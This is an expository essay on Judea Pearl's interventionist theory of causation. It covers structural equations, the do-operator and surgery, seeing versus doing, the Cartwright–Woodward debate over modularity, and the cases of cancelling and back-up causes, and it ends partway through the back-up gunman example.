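# Pearl's interventionist account of causation: what it means to say that X causes Y

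## The problem the account answers, and the few concepts it needs

On an interventionist account of causation, to say that X causes Y is to say how Y would respond if something changed X and nothing else. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave this idea a mathematical form, which many epidemiologists and social scientists have since adopted.

Two of Pearl's stock examples show what the account is for. A barometer's needle drops before a storm, and a rooster crows before sunrise. Both sequences are very regular, and anyone who sees the needle drop does well to expect rain. But pushing the needle back up won't keep the rain away, and waking the rooster at midnight won't make the sun rise earlier. In the podcast interview *Judea Pearl on Cause and Effect*, Pearl told the physicist Sean Carroll that a robot equipped only with equations would mistakenly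 move the barometer to try to prevent tomorrow's rain.

Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, the text of a 1996 public lecture, draws two questions from such cases. The first is how people learn that a connection is causal, given that they experience only things occurring together, which is not enough to show causation. The second is what difference it makes to know that a connection is causal.

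The obvious difference causal knowledge makes is to how we act. If crowing caused the sunrise, we could shorten the night by waking the rooster early. Pearl thinks there is more to it, partly because the equations of physics don't mark one side as the cause, as Bertrand Russell complained in 1913, and partly because ordinary logic can lead to false conclusions about causes. Suppose a computer is told that if the grass is wet, it has rained, and that if someone smashes a bottle of water over the grass, the grass will be wet. It will conclude that if someone smashes the bottle, it has rained. Wet grass is evidence of rain when we find it that way but not when we have just wetted it ourselves, and logic uses the same "if" for both cases. Pearl's strategy is to work out first what causal knowledge is used for, in the hope that the puzzle of how we learn it will then seem less difficult.

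### The vocabulary

A variable is any property that can take more than one value. In the textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) suggest thinking of a variable as a question and its value as the answer. For example, the answer to "How old is this participant?" might be 38. An event, in the technical sense, is a variable having some value, so a patient's being over 40 counts as an event even though nothing happens.

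Two variables are associated if learning the value of one changes the probabilities for the other. The probability that Y is 1 given that we see X is 1 is usually written P(Y=1 | X=1). In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie give the example of using a shop's sales records to work out what proportion of customers who bought toothpaste also bought dental floss. This proportion helps with prediction, but we can't tell from it whether buying toothpaste leads people to buy floss, or the reverse, or neither.

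A confounder is a variable that influences both X and Y and so makes them associated even if neither causes the other. Air pressure is a confounder for the needle and the storm. A confounder can also disguise a real effect. In a made-up study by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, people who exercise more have lower cholesterol than others their age. The trend reverses when the age groups are pooled, because older people in the study exercise more and also have higher cholesterol at any level of exercise.

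The word "influences" in that definition is itself causal, and Pearl holds that no statistical phrase can replace it. In the survey article *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009) rejects the common definition of a confounder as anything associated with both the treatment and the outcome, because a step on the way from treatment to outcome also fits that description. Suppose a drug works by lowering blood pressure. Blood pressure after treatment is then associated with both taking the drug and recovering, but it is part of how the drug works, not a confounder. More generally, Pearl holds that every causal conclusion rests on at least one causal assumption that observational data cannot test.

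Stating such assumptions takes a notation that algebra doesn't supply. Let x be the severity of a disease and y the severity of a symptom, and write

y = βx + u

where β is the amount by which the symptom worsens for each unit of disease, and u collects everything else that affects the symptom. Algebra allows us to rearrange this as x = (y − u)/β, which is just as true, though nobody thinks the symptom produces the disease. Pearl therefore reads a structural equation in one direction only, like an assignment in a computer program: the process that fixes y takes x and u as inputs and yields y as output.

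The term u is a background factor, a real influence (such as genes or income) that the modeller has chosen not to explain. It differs from the leftover term in a statistical regression, which looks similar but is uncorrelated with x by construction. A background factor may well be correlated with whatever produces x, in which case the model has an unmeasured confounder.

A structural causal model is a set of these equations, one for each variable that the model explains. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give the full definition as four items:

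- U, the background factors;
- V, the variables the model explains;
- F, a set of functions, one for each variable in V, which yields its value from some of the other variables and background factors;
- P(U), a probability distribution over the background factors.

All the randomness in the model comes from P(U), the probability distribution over the background factors. Once those factors are fixed, the functions determine every other variable. X is a direct cause of Y when X is an input to the function for Y. X is an indirect cause of Y when a chain of variables leads from X to Y, each an input to the function for the next.

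A causal diagram is a drawing of the model with an arrow from each direct cause to the variable that responds to it. In the barometer example, arrows run from air pressure to the needle and from air pressure to the storm, but none runs between the needle and the storm. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because an arrow only allows for a direct influence, whose strength could be zero, while a missing arrow rules that influence out. Pearl says that a variable "listens to" its direct causes, so the needle listens to the air pressure and the rooster listens to the glow in the sky. He admits that this is a metaphor. It means that the mechanism that fixes the needle's position takes the pressure as an input.

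### Seeing and doing

A small calculation shows why the probability of Y given that we see X can differ from the probability of Y given that we set X. Let U be a hidden common cause of X and Y that equals 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and let the structural equations be X = U and Y = U. For example, U = 1 could mean that air pressure is low, X = 1 that the barometer needle points to "storm", and Y = 1 that a storm comes. Pressure is then low on three days in ten, and the needle points to "storm" and storms come on exactly those days.

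Suppose someone watches the needle for a thousand days. On about 300 days it points to "storm" and a storm comes, and on the other 700 or so neither happens. A storm comes every time the needle points to "storm", so P(Y=1 | X=1) = 1. Now suppose someone pins the needle to "storm" on all thousand days. The needle no longer depends on the pressure, so X = 1 replaces X = U in the model, while Y = U stays the same. Storms still come on about 300 days. Pearl writes this as P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.3, where do(X=1) means that an intervention has set X to 1. The probability of a storm is also 0.3 if the needle is pinned to "fair".

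| Probability of a storm | Needle at "storm" (X=1) | Needle at "fair" (X=0) |
|---|---|---|
| Given that we see the needle there | 1 | 0 |
| Given that we put the needle there | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The top row shows the strongest possible association, and the bottom row shows no effect. *A Cubical Formalisation of Topos Causal Models* (Sargsyan, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the general case. If U equals 1 with any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, seeing gives a probability of 1 and doing gives a probability of p.

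A different model, with no hidden variables, can produce the same records. In this model, X equals 1 with probability 0.3, nothing else in the model affects X, and Y = X. A thousand days of records again show 300 days of one kind and 700 of the other. But here setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 every time, so seeing X = 1 and setting X to 1 give the same probability for Y. Someone deciding whether to move the needle has to know which model holds, and you can't tell that from the records alone. The two readings are easy to confuse because they often give the same number when there is no confounding.

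### From Hume to Pearl

Most accounts of how this distinction was lost and recovered are Pearl's own, and he describes a history of neglect. He begins with David Hume, who held in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that we remember flame and heat in "constant conjunction" and, for no other reason, call one the cause and the other the effect. The standard objection is that a rooster's crow regularly precedes sunrise but doesn't cause it, and Pearl finds it hard to believe that Hume missed this.

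In 1888 Francis Galton compared the length of people's forearms with the size of their heads and found that, on suitably scaled axes, the slope of the best-fitting line is the same whichever variable goes on which axis. That slope is the correlation, a directionless measure of how closely two variables go together. Galton's follower Karl Pearson took this as a reason to abandon causation. In the 1911 edition of *The Grammar of Science*, he called cause and effect a "fetish" and proposed replacing it with the contingency table, a grid that counts how often each value of one variable occurs with each value of another. But such a table can't distinguish the hidden-cause model of the needle and the storm from the direct-cause model, because both produce the same grid.

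Pearl largely blames Pearson for the long silence about causes in statistics. *Wright's path analysis*, an article in *Theoria*, seems right to dispute this. It points out that correlation coefficients are an essential part of the first mathematical method for handling causes.

The geneticist Sewall Wright developed the method. In 1921 he added arrows to his equations to show the direction of influence, and gave rules for calculating the expected correlations from the strengths of the arrows. In the disease example, with both variables scaled to a variance of 1, the correlation between disease and symptom equals β if their background factors are unrelated. If those factors are related, the correlation equals β plus the covariance of those factors, so β can't be determined from the correlation alone. Critics accused Wright of deriving causes from correlations. Pearl (2022) reports in the interview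 *Causal Inference* that Wright replied that his conclusions came from correlations combined with causal assumptions. Pearl still takes the same position.

*Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (Pearl, 2014) credits the economist Haavelmo with recognizing in 1943 what economists mean by an equation such as y = ax plus an error term. Haavelmo wrote a year later that the economist has in mind "some actual experiment, or some design of an experiment". On this reading, a is the change in y for each unit by which someone moves x, which may differ from the slope that best fits past data. Haavelmo also used such a model to predict consumption under a policy in which the government holds national income at a chosen level. He changed the equation for income and left those for consumption and private investment as they were.

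In *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, Wold and Strotz (1960) set out to say when a parameter in a system of simultaneous equations has a causal interpretation. According to Pearl, their decisive step was to delete the equation for the manipulated variable, which they did to simulate price fixing. In 1991, Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines applied the deletion to diagrams by removing arrows. The core idea, that an intervention is a change to one equation, was about fifty years old when Pearl began publishing on it in 1993. He largely added tools: the do symbol with rules for reasoning about it, tests on a diagram that show when observational data are enough to calculate an effect, and a way to compute what would have happened otherwise.

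### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers questions about association, such as whether people who have taken aspirin are less likely to have a headache an hour later, which we can answer from records. Doing covers questions about interventions, such as whether my headache will go if I take an aspirin now. Imagining covers questions about what would have happened if events had been different, which philosophers call counterfactuals. An example is whether my headache, which went after I took an aspirin, would have gone without it.

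Pearl gives imagining a level of its own, even though a question about an intervention is also a kind of "what if". His reason, in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), is that nobody can go back to patients who took a drug and observe them not having taken it. In the barometer model, imagining, intervening and seeing give three different probabilities of a storm for the same needle position. Suppose that today the needle pointed to "storm" and a storm came. Would it have come if someone had held the needle at "fair"? Yes, with probability 1, because today's facts show that the pressure was low. For a day we know nothing about, the probability of a storm with the needle held at "fair" is 0.3. Among days on which we merely see the needle at "fair", it is 0.

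Anyone who can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions, but the reverse is not generally true. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all structural causal models, no amount of data from one level settles every question at the levels above it. The three-part scheme remains standard, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) presents it in much the same form.

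Pearl's account deals first with variables and then with single events. In the interview with Carroll, he contrasts "careless driving causes accidents", which relates two variables, with "I was late because of the traffic jam", which relates two events on a particular day. Philosophers call the general kind "type causation" and the particular kind "token causation". The arrows in a diagram join variables, so a diagram represents general claims, and judging what caused a single event also requires the facts of the case.

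The account may also need a finer notion of cause. When ten riflemen fire at a prisoner, each bullet would have been enough to kill him, but he would still have died if any one of them had missed. Pearl therefore computes separately how far a shot was sufficient for the death and how far it was necessary. One can accept the general claim that shooting people kills them without settling this case.

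## How to work out what changing X would do to Y

Anyone who has a structural causal model of a system can calculate what Y would do if something changed X. The steps are:

1. Write one equation for each mechanism, with the variable that the mechanism fixes on the left and its inputs on the right.
2. Find the equation that has X on the left and delete it.
3. Put X = x in its place, where x is the value you want to try.
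4. Leave the other equations alone and solve the whole set again.
5. Repeat with another value of x and see whether the solution for Y changes.

Pearl calls the deletion and replacement "surgery". If the solution for Y changes with x, then X is a cause of Y.

### Surgery on a small circuit

In his 1996 lecture, Pearl performs the surgery on a circuit with two components. A multiplier doubles the input X to give Y, and an adder adds 1 to Y to give Z:

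Y = 2X
Z = Y + 1

Suppose X is 5. If nobody interferes, Y is 10 and Z is 11. Now suppose someone holds Y at 0. The multiplier no longer controls Y, so we delete Y = 2X and write Y = 0. The adder works as before, so Z is 1. X stays at 5, because it comes from outside the circuit and doesn't depend on Y in the model. If someone holds Y at 3 instead, Z is 4 and X is still 5.

Pearl generalizes this in his formal definition of a cause, which he gave in the lecture and reprinted in his book *Causality*. Y is a cause of Z if, after we delete Y's own equation, the solution for Z "will depend on the new value we substitute for Y". So in this circuit Y is a cause of Z but not of X.

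This definition is about the overall effect of one variable on another, so it can miss influences that cancel out. Suppose a pill raises blood pressure directly but also releases a hormone that lowers it by the same amount. If X is the dose, H the hormone level and B the change in blood pressure, the equations are H = X and B = X − H. B is then 0 at every dose, so by Pearl's definition X is not a cause of B, even though X is an input to the equation for B. If we also hold H at 0 with a second surgery, then B = X, which shows the direct influence of the dose.

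### Why the same algebra can give a different answer

Algebra lets us rewrite the two circuit equations as

X = Y/2
Y = Z − 1

Any values of X, Y and Z that satisfy the first pair also satisfy this one, so we could not choose between the pairs by recording signals in the undisturbed circuit. But surgery gives different results, because the equation with Y on the left is now Y = Z − 1. To set Y to 0, we delete that equation and keep X = Y/2. X then equals 0, and Z is unaffected because no remaining equation contains it.

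| | Multiplier and adder | The same algebra, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | Y = 2X and Z = Y + 1 | X = Y/2 and Y = Z − 1 |
| Equation that surgery deletes | Y = 2X | Y = Z − 1 |
| Result of setting Y to 0 | Z becomes 1, X is unaffected | X becomes 0, Z is unaffected |

The rewritten pair describes a different machine, in which Z is the input, one component subtracts 1 from it to give Y, and another halves Y to give X.

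We can also rewrite the equations so that neither describes a component of any machine. For example, 2X − 2Y + Z = 1 and Z − 2X = 1 have the same solutions as the pairs above. But we couldn't use them to work out what happens if someone sets Y to 0 because, as Pearl puts it, there is then no such thing as "the equation for Y".

An algebraic equation specifies only which values can occur together. To perform surgery, we also need to know which equation describes the mechanism that fixes Y. The causal content of the model therefore lies in the assignment of equations to variables, which the causal diagram records. In the original circuit the arrows run from X to Y and from Y to Z, while in the rewritten one they run from Z to Y and from Y to X. Pearl's answer to Russell's complaint that the equations of physics are symmetrical starts from this point. "A causes B" and "B causes A" belong to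 different models, and we test them by deleting different equations.

### The formal definitions

Surgery on a structural causal model M of any size replaces the function for X with the constant x. The altered model, Mₓ, keeps the variables of M, all the other functions and the probabilities P(U) of the background factors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* quotes Pearl's description of an intervention as lifting X from the influence of its old mechanism "while keeping all other mechanisms undisturbed". In the diagram, we erase every arrow that points into X and keep those that start from it.

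P(y | do(x)) is the probability that Y has the value y in the altered model. If Yₓ(u) stands for the solution for Y in Mₓ when the background factors have the values u, then

P(y | do(x)) = the sum of P(u) over all u for which Yₓ(u) = y

In other words, we solve the altered model once for each possible state of the background and add up the probabilities of the states in which Y comes out as y. (This is for variables with separate values. Continuous variables need an integral instead of a sum.)

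A plumbing example that the philosopher James Woodward, in *Invariance, Modularity, and All That*, borrows from his colleague Daniel Hausman shows how this works when a system has more than one route. Salt water flows from chamber 1 into chambers 2 and 3, and from both of those into chamber 4. Writing X₁ to X₄ for the salt concentrations, the equations are

X₂ = aX₁
X₃ = bX₁
X₄ = cX₂ + dX₃

Let all four coefficients be one half, and suppose that X₁ is 8 on half of all days ("weak days") and 16 on the other half ("strong days"). If nobody interferes, the other three concentrations are all 4 on weak days and all 8 on strong days. To work out what holding X₂ at 4 every day would do to the concentration in chamber 4, we replace X₂ = ½X₁ with X₂ = 4. On weak days X₄ is still 4. On strong days X₃ is still 8, so X₄ is 2 + 4 = 6. Hence P(X₄=4 | do(X₂=4)) = ½. By contrast, P(X₄=4 | X₂=4) = 1, because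 without interference X₂ is 4 only on weak days, when X₄ is also 4.

Holding X₂ at 10 instead makes X₄ equal 7 on weak days and 9 on strong days, so moving X₂ from 4 to 10 adds 3 to X₄ on either kind of day. Strengthening the brine in chamber 1 on a weak day until X₂ rises from 4 to 10 would raise X₄ by 6, because the extra salt would also arrive through chamber 3. That rise of 6 is the effect of changing X₁, which takes a different surgery to work out.

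Pearl uses "causal effect" for the whole distribution P(y | do(x)). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this mixes the contribution of X with that of everything else that affects Y. To isolate the contribution of X, we have to compare two settings of X, as we just did with 4 and 10. In a linear model like this one, the difference is the same whatever values the other variables take, but in other models it can depend on them. For example, an "and" gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, so switching one input from 0 to 1 changes the output only if the other input is 1. When we say how much X affects Y, we may therefore need to specify the conditions.

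A question about changing X also needs to specify which value X takes. Suppose that Y is 3 when X is exactly 1.5 and at no other time, and that X is 1.5 now. Consider the conditional "if X were between 1 and 3, Y would be 3". It is true on the standard philosophical theory of such conditionals, due to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, because we judge it by the possible situation most like the actual one, and X is actually in that range already. On an interventionist reading it is false, since setting X to 2 or 2.5 would not make Y equal 3. The interventionist answer seems more useful to anybody planning to change X.

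### Why modularity makes untried changes predictable

Surgery changes one equation and keeps the rest. The result is a good prediction only if an intervention can change the corresponding mechanism in the world without changing the others. This assumption is called modularity, or autonomy in economics.

Pearl takes the idea from engineering. An engineer with a drawing of a circuit of "and" gates and "or" gates can tell what the output will be if someone forces a signal to 0, connects it to another signal, or swaps one kind of gate for the other, even if the designer never considered the change. The drawing makes this possible because it shows what each gate does separately, and a gate goes on doing the same thing when its neighbours change. A complete table of the circuit's inputs and outputs would not be enough, because it covers only the circuit as built.

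In a circuit of twenty gates, there are more than a million ways to choose which gates to override. Modularity lets us work out the result of each choice from just twenty descriptions, one for each gate, when we might otherwise have to learn every result from experience.

Pearl thinks that understanding something deeply also means being able to work out what would happen if things changed. Nobody can control the moon, but someone who knows the theory of gravitation can work out what would happen to the tides if a meteor hit the moon or if the gravitational constant halved. They also know that nothing we ordinarily do on Earth will affect the tides.

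### Cartwright's toaster

Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, thinks that circuits like Pearl's are a special case. In *Modularity* (2001), she distinguishes two possible meanings of the word. The first is that for each effect in a system, there could be a second system with the same causal laws, except that a new law sets the value of that effect. The second is that each effect has its own cause, which can set it to any value without changing the other effects. She argues that not every causal system has such a cause for each effect.

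Cartwright's main example is a toaster. As it heats up, a sensor expands until it touches a plate and completes an electrical circuit. An electromagnet then pulls a catch, which releases a lever, and the lever pushes the rack open. The lever's movement also breaks the circuit. So the lever has two effects, and if modularity holds, something must be able to move the rack without affecting the circuit. But the rack is bolted to the lever and has to move with it as long as the toaster is intact, so Cartwright thinks there is no cause that moves only the rack.

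Cartwright thinks it is a mistake to count the bolting as a further cause of the rack's movement. The bolts are part of why the toaster obeys the causal laws it does, so she does not list them among the causes at work inside a toaster that already obeys those laws.

She also thinks the doctrine has strange consequences. It seems to imply that nobody could build a bomb that can't be defused, or a machine, sealed in a vacuum, whose parts nobody can reach without disturbing them all. If someone did build one, a believer in universal modularity would have to say that what happened inside it wasn't causation, even if it looked like causation. Whether C causes E would also depend on how C comes about, though we would normally expect it to depend on C and E.

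Following a suggestion by the philosopher Arthur Fine, Cartwright suspects that people believe this because they confuse what makes a causal claim true with what makes it easy to test. If X has a private cause, we can use that cause to vary X and watch what happens to Y. But we can often test the claim without one. Suppose that one turn of a knob raises X by 2 and another variable, W, by 1, and that we already know that each unit of W adds 3 to Y. If a turn of the knob raises Y by 11, then W accounts for 3 of this and X for the other 8, so each unit of X adds 4. If the knob affected only X, we would have nothing to subtract, but we would still need to know that. Cartwright concludes that the simple test needs no less background knowledge than the complicated one.

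This part of her case is convincing. X can affect Y, and an experimenter can measure that effect, even in a system where nothing changes X alone.

### The replies

Woodward replies that you can easily move the rack without the lever by unbolting the lever or sawing it off. He doesn't think it matters whether the result is still a toaster of the same design. The causal facts about the parts don't depend on the design either, since a rigid lever bolted to a rigid rack will move the rack in any machine where both are free to move.

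Unbolting the rack does show that the two mechanisms can be separated. But it does so by replacing the law that governs the rack, and Cartwright's paper sets aside that kind of modularity. It doesn't supply the private cause that she says is missing from a working toaster. Surgery also replaces laws, so the toaster is no obstacle to it. Cartwright's claim about replacing laws is more modest. She accepts the idea of an alternative set of laws, but sees no reason to assume that the right alternatives are always possible.

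Hausman and Woodward (1999) argue in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* that a set of equations represents causal relationships correctly only if each equation can be changed without changing any other. Woodward's later chapter restates the argument. If every possible way of fixing the needle in the barometer model also disrupted the equation that links pressure to storms, then fixing the needle would change the weather even when the pressure stayed the same. But according to the model, the needle has no influence on the weather, so the model must be wrong or incomplete.

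Cartwright doesn't accept the starting point, because she holds that causal equations are meant to list all the causes of each effect and give the form of the law that connects them. She sees no reason why the same equations should also settle what would happen if one of the laws stopped holding. Woodward replies that she owes us an account of what it means to list the causes of something, if it doesn't mean anything about what would happen under manipulation. He thinks she hasn't given one, partly because she believes there are many kinds of causal relation with no single shared meaning. So the argument from misdescription works well for people who already read causal equations as predictions about interventions, but it gives Cartwright little reason to start doing so.

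In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward acknowledged that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their original argument and set out to rebuild it. They said some of her criticisms of the link between causation and manipulation did not persuade them, but they put off responding to those.

Pearl (2007) took up Cartwright's criticisms in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, a blog post about her book *Hunting Causes and Using Them*, and returned to them in the second edition of *Causality*. There he argues that surgery is an operation on symbols and doesn't require anyone to be able to alter one physical mechanism at a time. Setting X means overruling the mechanism that normally fixes it, and the mechanism itself can stay unchanged.

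His example is two objects in free fall. Each accelerates at the rate g, so the equations are a₁ = g and a₂ = g. Catching the first object changes its equation to a₁ = 0 and leaves the second equation as it was. Gravity still pulls on the first object, but the hand supplies an equal force in the opposite direction. The two mechanisms can therefore be changed separately, although they seem inseparable because nobody can change the Earth's gravity for only one of the objects.

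This is a good answer to the worry that two mechanisms might depend on the same physical feature, because it shows that we can often control a variable without touching that feature. It doesn't guarantee that any action available to us will match the surgery. Pearl can treat that as a further question because he later denies that being manipulable is what makes something a cause, but anyone using the model to decide what to do needs to answer it.

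### How much modularity to assume

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what it means to say that the behaviour of one part of a mechanism "can" be changed independently of the others. *What Is a Mechanism?* (Woodward 2002) requires only that such a change be possible in principle. By that standard, the bomb that nobody can defuse is no counterexample, as long as we can coherently describe what would happen if its fuse failed and the other parts kept working. Cartwright requires a more robust kind of possibility. A weaker requirement makes modularity easier to defend as a universal truth, but less informative about what will happen when somebody modifies the actual device.

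The other difficulty is how to count mechanisms. Cartwright suggests that two distinct mechanisms might occupy the same place, so that nobody could disrupt one without disrupting the other. Woodward considers mirror neurons, brain cells that seem to be active both when an animal grasps a peanut and when it sees another animal do so. Damage to these cells would impair both the ability to grasp and the ability to perceive grasping. But each ability also uses other cells, and we could in principle interfere with those separately. If two mechanisms shared every part, Woodward would ask why we should count them as two rather than as one mechanism that does two things.

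There is a danger of circularity here, because if we count two mechanisms as distinct only when something can disrupt them separately, then it is true by definition that distinct mechanisms can be disrupted separately. Woodward challenges his opponents to find a better way of counting mechanisms, but he concedes that a closer look may turn up real exceptions to modularity. He suggests that modularity may be like the assumptions our visual system relies on, an analogy he takes from the psychologist Alison Gopnik. We see shapes partly by assuming that light comes from above, which is usually right but occasionally produces an illusion. Similarly, modularity could be a default assumption that holds in most of the situations where people reason about causes.

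That seems the best position for someone using Pearl's procedure. They only need the mechanisms in their own model to stay the same under the change they have in mind, and they can check whether those mechanisms would. The procedure doesn't require every causal system to be modular.

### What a failure looks like

The usual sign of trouble is that someone fixes one variable and an equation elsewhere in the model stops fitting. Suppose that an investigator records X, Y and Z in an undisturbed system and finds that two equations fit perfectly:

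Y = 2X
Z = 7X

Suppose that the true mechanism for Z is Z = X + 3Y. Substituting 2X for Y gives Z = 7X, so the two models fit the records equally well and are called observationally equivalent. If the investigator then holds Y at 0 and varies X, the fitted model implies that Z should still rise by 7 for each unit of X, but Z rises by only 1. The fitted equation for Z no longer holds once the investigator changes the equation for Y.

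The investigator's 7 is the sum of 1 from X's direct influence on Z and 6 from its influence through Y. Putting Y back into the equation for Z fixes the problem, because Z = X + 3Y holds both before and after someone takes control of Y. This is why Pearl wants each equation to stay separate even when algebra would let us merge two of them. Woodward concludes that when models are observationally equivalent, we should prefer the modular one.

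Cartwright would accept Z = 7X as correct, because she assumes that a correct causal equation stays correct when we replace an effect in it with a function of that effect's own causes. Her view has some merit, since Z = 7X gives the right value of Z when someone sets X and lets X determine Y, and goes wrong only when someone sets Y.

A surprising result doesn't always mean that the equations are wrong. In the salt-water system, suppose that workers fit a new pipe to chamber 2 to hold X₂ at 10, and accidentally break the pipe from chamber 1 to chamber 3. On a weak day the model predicts that X₄ will be 7, but no salt now arrives through chamber 3, so X₄ is only 5. The equations correctly described the original system, but the workers changed two mechanisms instead of one.

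It helps to set the same variable in several ways. On Woodward's definition, a set of equations is modular if, for each equation, at least one intervention on the variable it governs leaves all the other equations in force. One intervention that disturbs another equation therefore doesn't refute modularity. If Z shifts by the same amount whichever method we use to set Y, the most likely explanation is that the diagram lacks an arrow from Y to Z. If the size of the shift depends on the method, the method is probably interfering with something else. If two variables can't be separated even in principle, as Woodward thinks is true of entangled quantum systems, we shouldn't model them as separate effects of a common cause.

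It also helps to measure other variables besides the outcome. Workers who tested only chamber 4 might conclude that chamber 2 matters less than they had thought. If they also tested chambers 1 and 3, they would find X₁ still at 8 and X₃ down from 4 to 0, and would know to look for a broken pipe.

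## How to decide which variable listens to which

Before surgery can start, somebody has to draw a causal diagram, deciding for each pair of variables whether an arrow runs between them and which way it points. Pearl told Carroll that "the only primitive we need" for this is "listens to". A primitive is a notion that a theory uses without defining it in more basic terms. For example, we draw no arrow between the barometer needle and the price of beans in China because we judge that neither listens to the other, even if they are indirectly connected.

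### One list for each variable

An arrow from X to Y means that X is an input to the function for Y. To find those inputs, Pearl (2019) asks in *Probabilistic Reasoning* which variable responds to which.

His simplest example is fire and smoke. Records of when the two occurred fit an arrow in either direction, because anyone who knows how common fires are and how often they produce smoke can also calculate how often smoke comes from a fire. To choose a direction, we ask what determines whether there is smoke, and fire is on the list. Then we ask what determines whether there is a fire. Fuel and sparks are on that list, but smoke isn't, so the arrow runs from fire to smoke. (One sentence in Pearl's text has it running from smoke to fire, but this is clearly a slip, because the rule that follows gives the right direction.)

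A larger example has five variables, and we can draw the diagram by taking them one at a time and listing what each responds to:

- the season responds to nothing else in the model;
- rain responds to the season;
- the lawn sprinkler, which is on more often in dry months, also responds to the season;
- the wetness of the grass responds to rain and to the sprinkler;
- the slipperiness of the grass responds to its wetness.

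This gives five arrows. The background factors represent all other influences, such as dew on the lawn.

Rain makes grass slippery only by making it wet, so no arrow runs directly from rain to slipperiness. Water from a sprinkler would make it just as slippery. If someone puts a tent over the lawn, rain no longer wets the grass and so no longer makes it slippery. Pearl represents the tent by deleting the arrow from rain to wetness and leaving the rest of the diagram unchanged.

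But suppose we had left wetness out of the model. Slipperiness would then respond to rain and the sprinkler, and we would draw arrows to it from both, though the lawn itself would be no different. So whether Y listens to X depends on which other variables we include. Pearl seems comfortable with this, and told Carroll that variables are man-made.

### Where the answers come from

Pearl thinks people decide which variable listens to which mostly from what they already know. He told Carroll that we have to combine data with knowledge, though how far data can also help with the arrows is a separate question. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie use "knowledge" to mean traces of past observations, past actions, education and "cultural mores" that seem relevant to the question. Researchers keep most of this in their heads and write down only the assumptions. Unexpected results may be a reason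 to revise the model.

This definition of knowledge is very generous. Cultural mores can include prejudices, and an arrow based on a prejudice looks the same on paper as one based on a century of physics. It seems sensible to ask for a reason for each arrow, and for each missing arrow too, since leaving one out is the stronger assumption. This is easy for a barometer, because we can open a typical one and see that the air squeezes a sealed metal capsule, which levers connect to the needle. We can't inspect a mechanism this way to find out whether people's incomes listen to their self-confidence.

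Pearl mentions some clues that people use when they can't see the mechanism, including order in time and power. He attributes the second to the economist Herbert Simon. The sun has vastly more energy than the rooster, so we assume that the sun influences the rooster and not the reverse. Neither clue is reliable by itself. The rooster crows before sunrise, so order in time would suggest that the crowing causes the sunrise. And a finger on a switch can control a furnace, although the furnace has far more energy.

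### Wiggling

Another way to find out whether Y listens to X is to change X and see whether Y changes. People often call this wiggling. The philosophers Phyllis Illari and Federica Russo use the word when they describe manipulationism, the family of views that explain causes as ways of changing their effects. Pearl and Mackenzie also use it, writing that an arrow from A to C means that "if we could wiggle only A", we would expect the probability of C to change. If the arrow is missing, wiggling A would not change C once we held C's direct causes constant. A correction to the same page adds the phrase "with C listening to B only", so the corrected passage uses both idioms.

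By holding B constant, they mean physically preventing it from varying, not picking out records in which B happened to have the same value.

"Wiggle only A" could mean changing A and letting everything else respond as it normally would, or changing A while holding everything else except C still. Suppose that A affects B, that B affects C, and that there are no other arrows. If we change A and let B respond, C will usually change, even though no arrow runs from A to C. If we hold B still, C won't change, so only the second kind of wiggling reliably matches the arrows.

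### When two influences cancel

Letting the other variables respond can also hide an arrow that is there. Take the equations

Z = 2X
Y = −6X + 3Z

Y listens to X, because X is an input to its equation. But each unit of X also adds 2 to Z, which adds 6 to Y and exactly makes up for the 6 that X takes away. To see the direct influence, we have to stop Z from responding:

| X | Y if Z responds as usual | Y if we hold Z at 2 |
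|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −6 |
| 3 | 0 | −12 |

The pill that raised blood pressure and also released a hormone that lowered it worked in the same way. For such cases, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes total causes from direct causes. X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while the other variables respond as usual. X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while further interventions hold every other variable in the model fixed at some value. In this example, X is a direct cause of Y but not a total cause.

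If Z = bX and Y = aX + cZ, then raising X by one unit changes Y by a directly and by bc through Z, for a total of a + bc. The total is zero when a = −bc, as it is here, with a = −6, b = 2 and c = 3.

Under Pearl's 1996 definition, X is a cause of Y if the solution for Y changes when we set X to different values. This definition identifies total causes, while "listens to" identifies direct ones. Carroll raised this difference with Pearl, suggesting that B might listen to A without A being the cause of what happens to B. Pearl agreed, because B also listens to other things, and A may influence some of them negatively.

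Whether the total or the direct effect matters depends on what we want to do. A doctor who hopes to change a patient's blood pressure needs the pill's total effect, which is zero. A chemist who thinks she can make a version that doesn't release the hormone needs the direct effect.

An exact balance like this is usually fragile. If c were 3.1 instead of 3, each unit of X would raise Y by 0.2, so someone who suspects cancellation can repeat the experiment in different conditions and check whether Y changes slightly. This won't help when something maintains the balance. For example, a good thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature in all sorts of weather, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the room doesn't lose heat to the cold air outside.

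### When there is a back-up

A back-up cause can also hide an arrow. Suppose one gunman shoots a victim dead, and a second gunman would have shot the victim if the first hadn't. Let A be 1 if the first gunman fires, B be 1 if the second fires, and D be 1 if the victim dies. Then B = 1 − A, and D is 1 if either A or B is 1. Changing A from 1 to 0 changes B from 0 to 1, so D stays at 1. The first gunman's shot is therefore not a total cause of the death, which is odd because that shot killed the victim.

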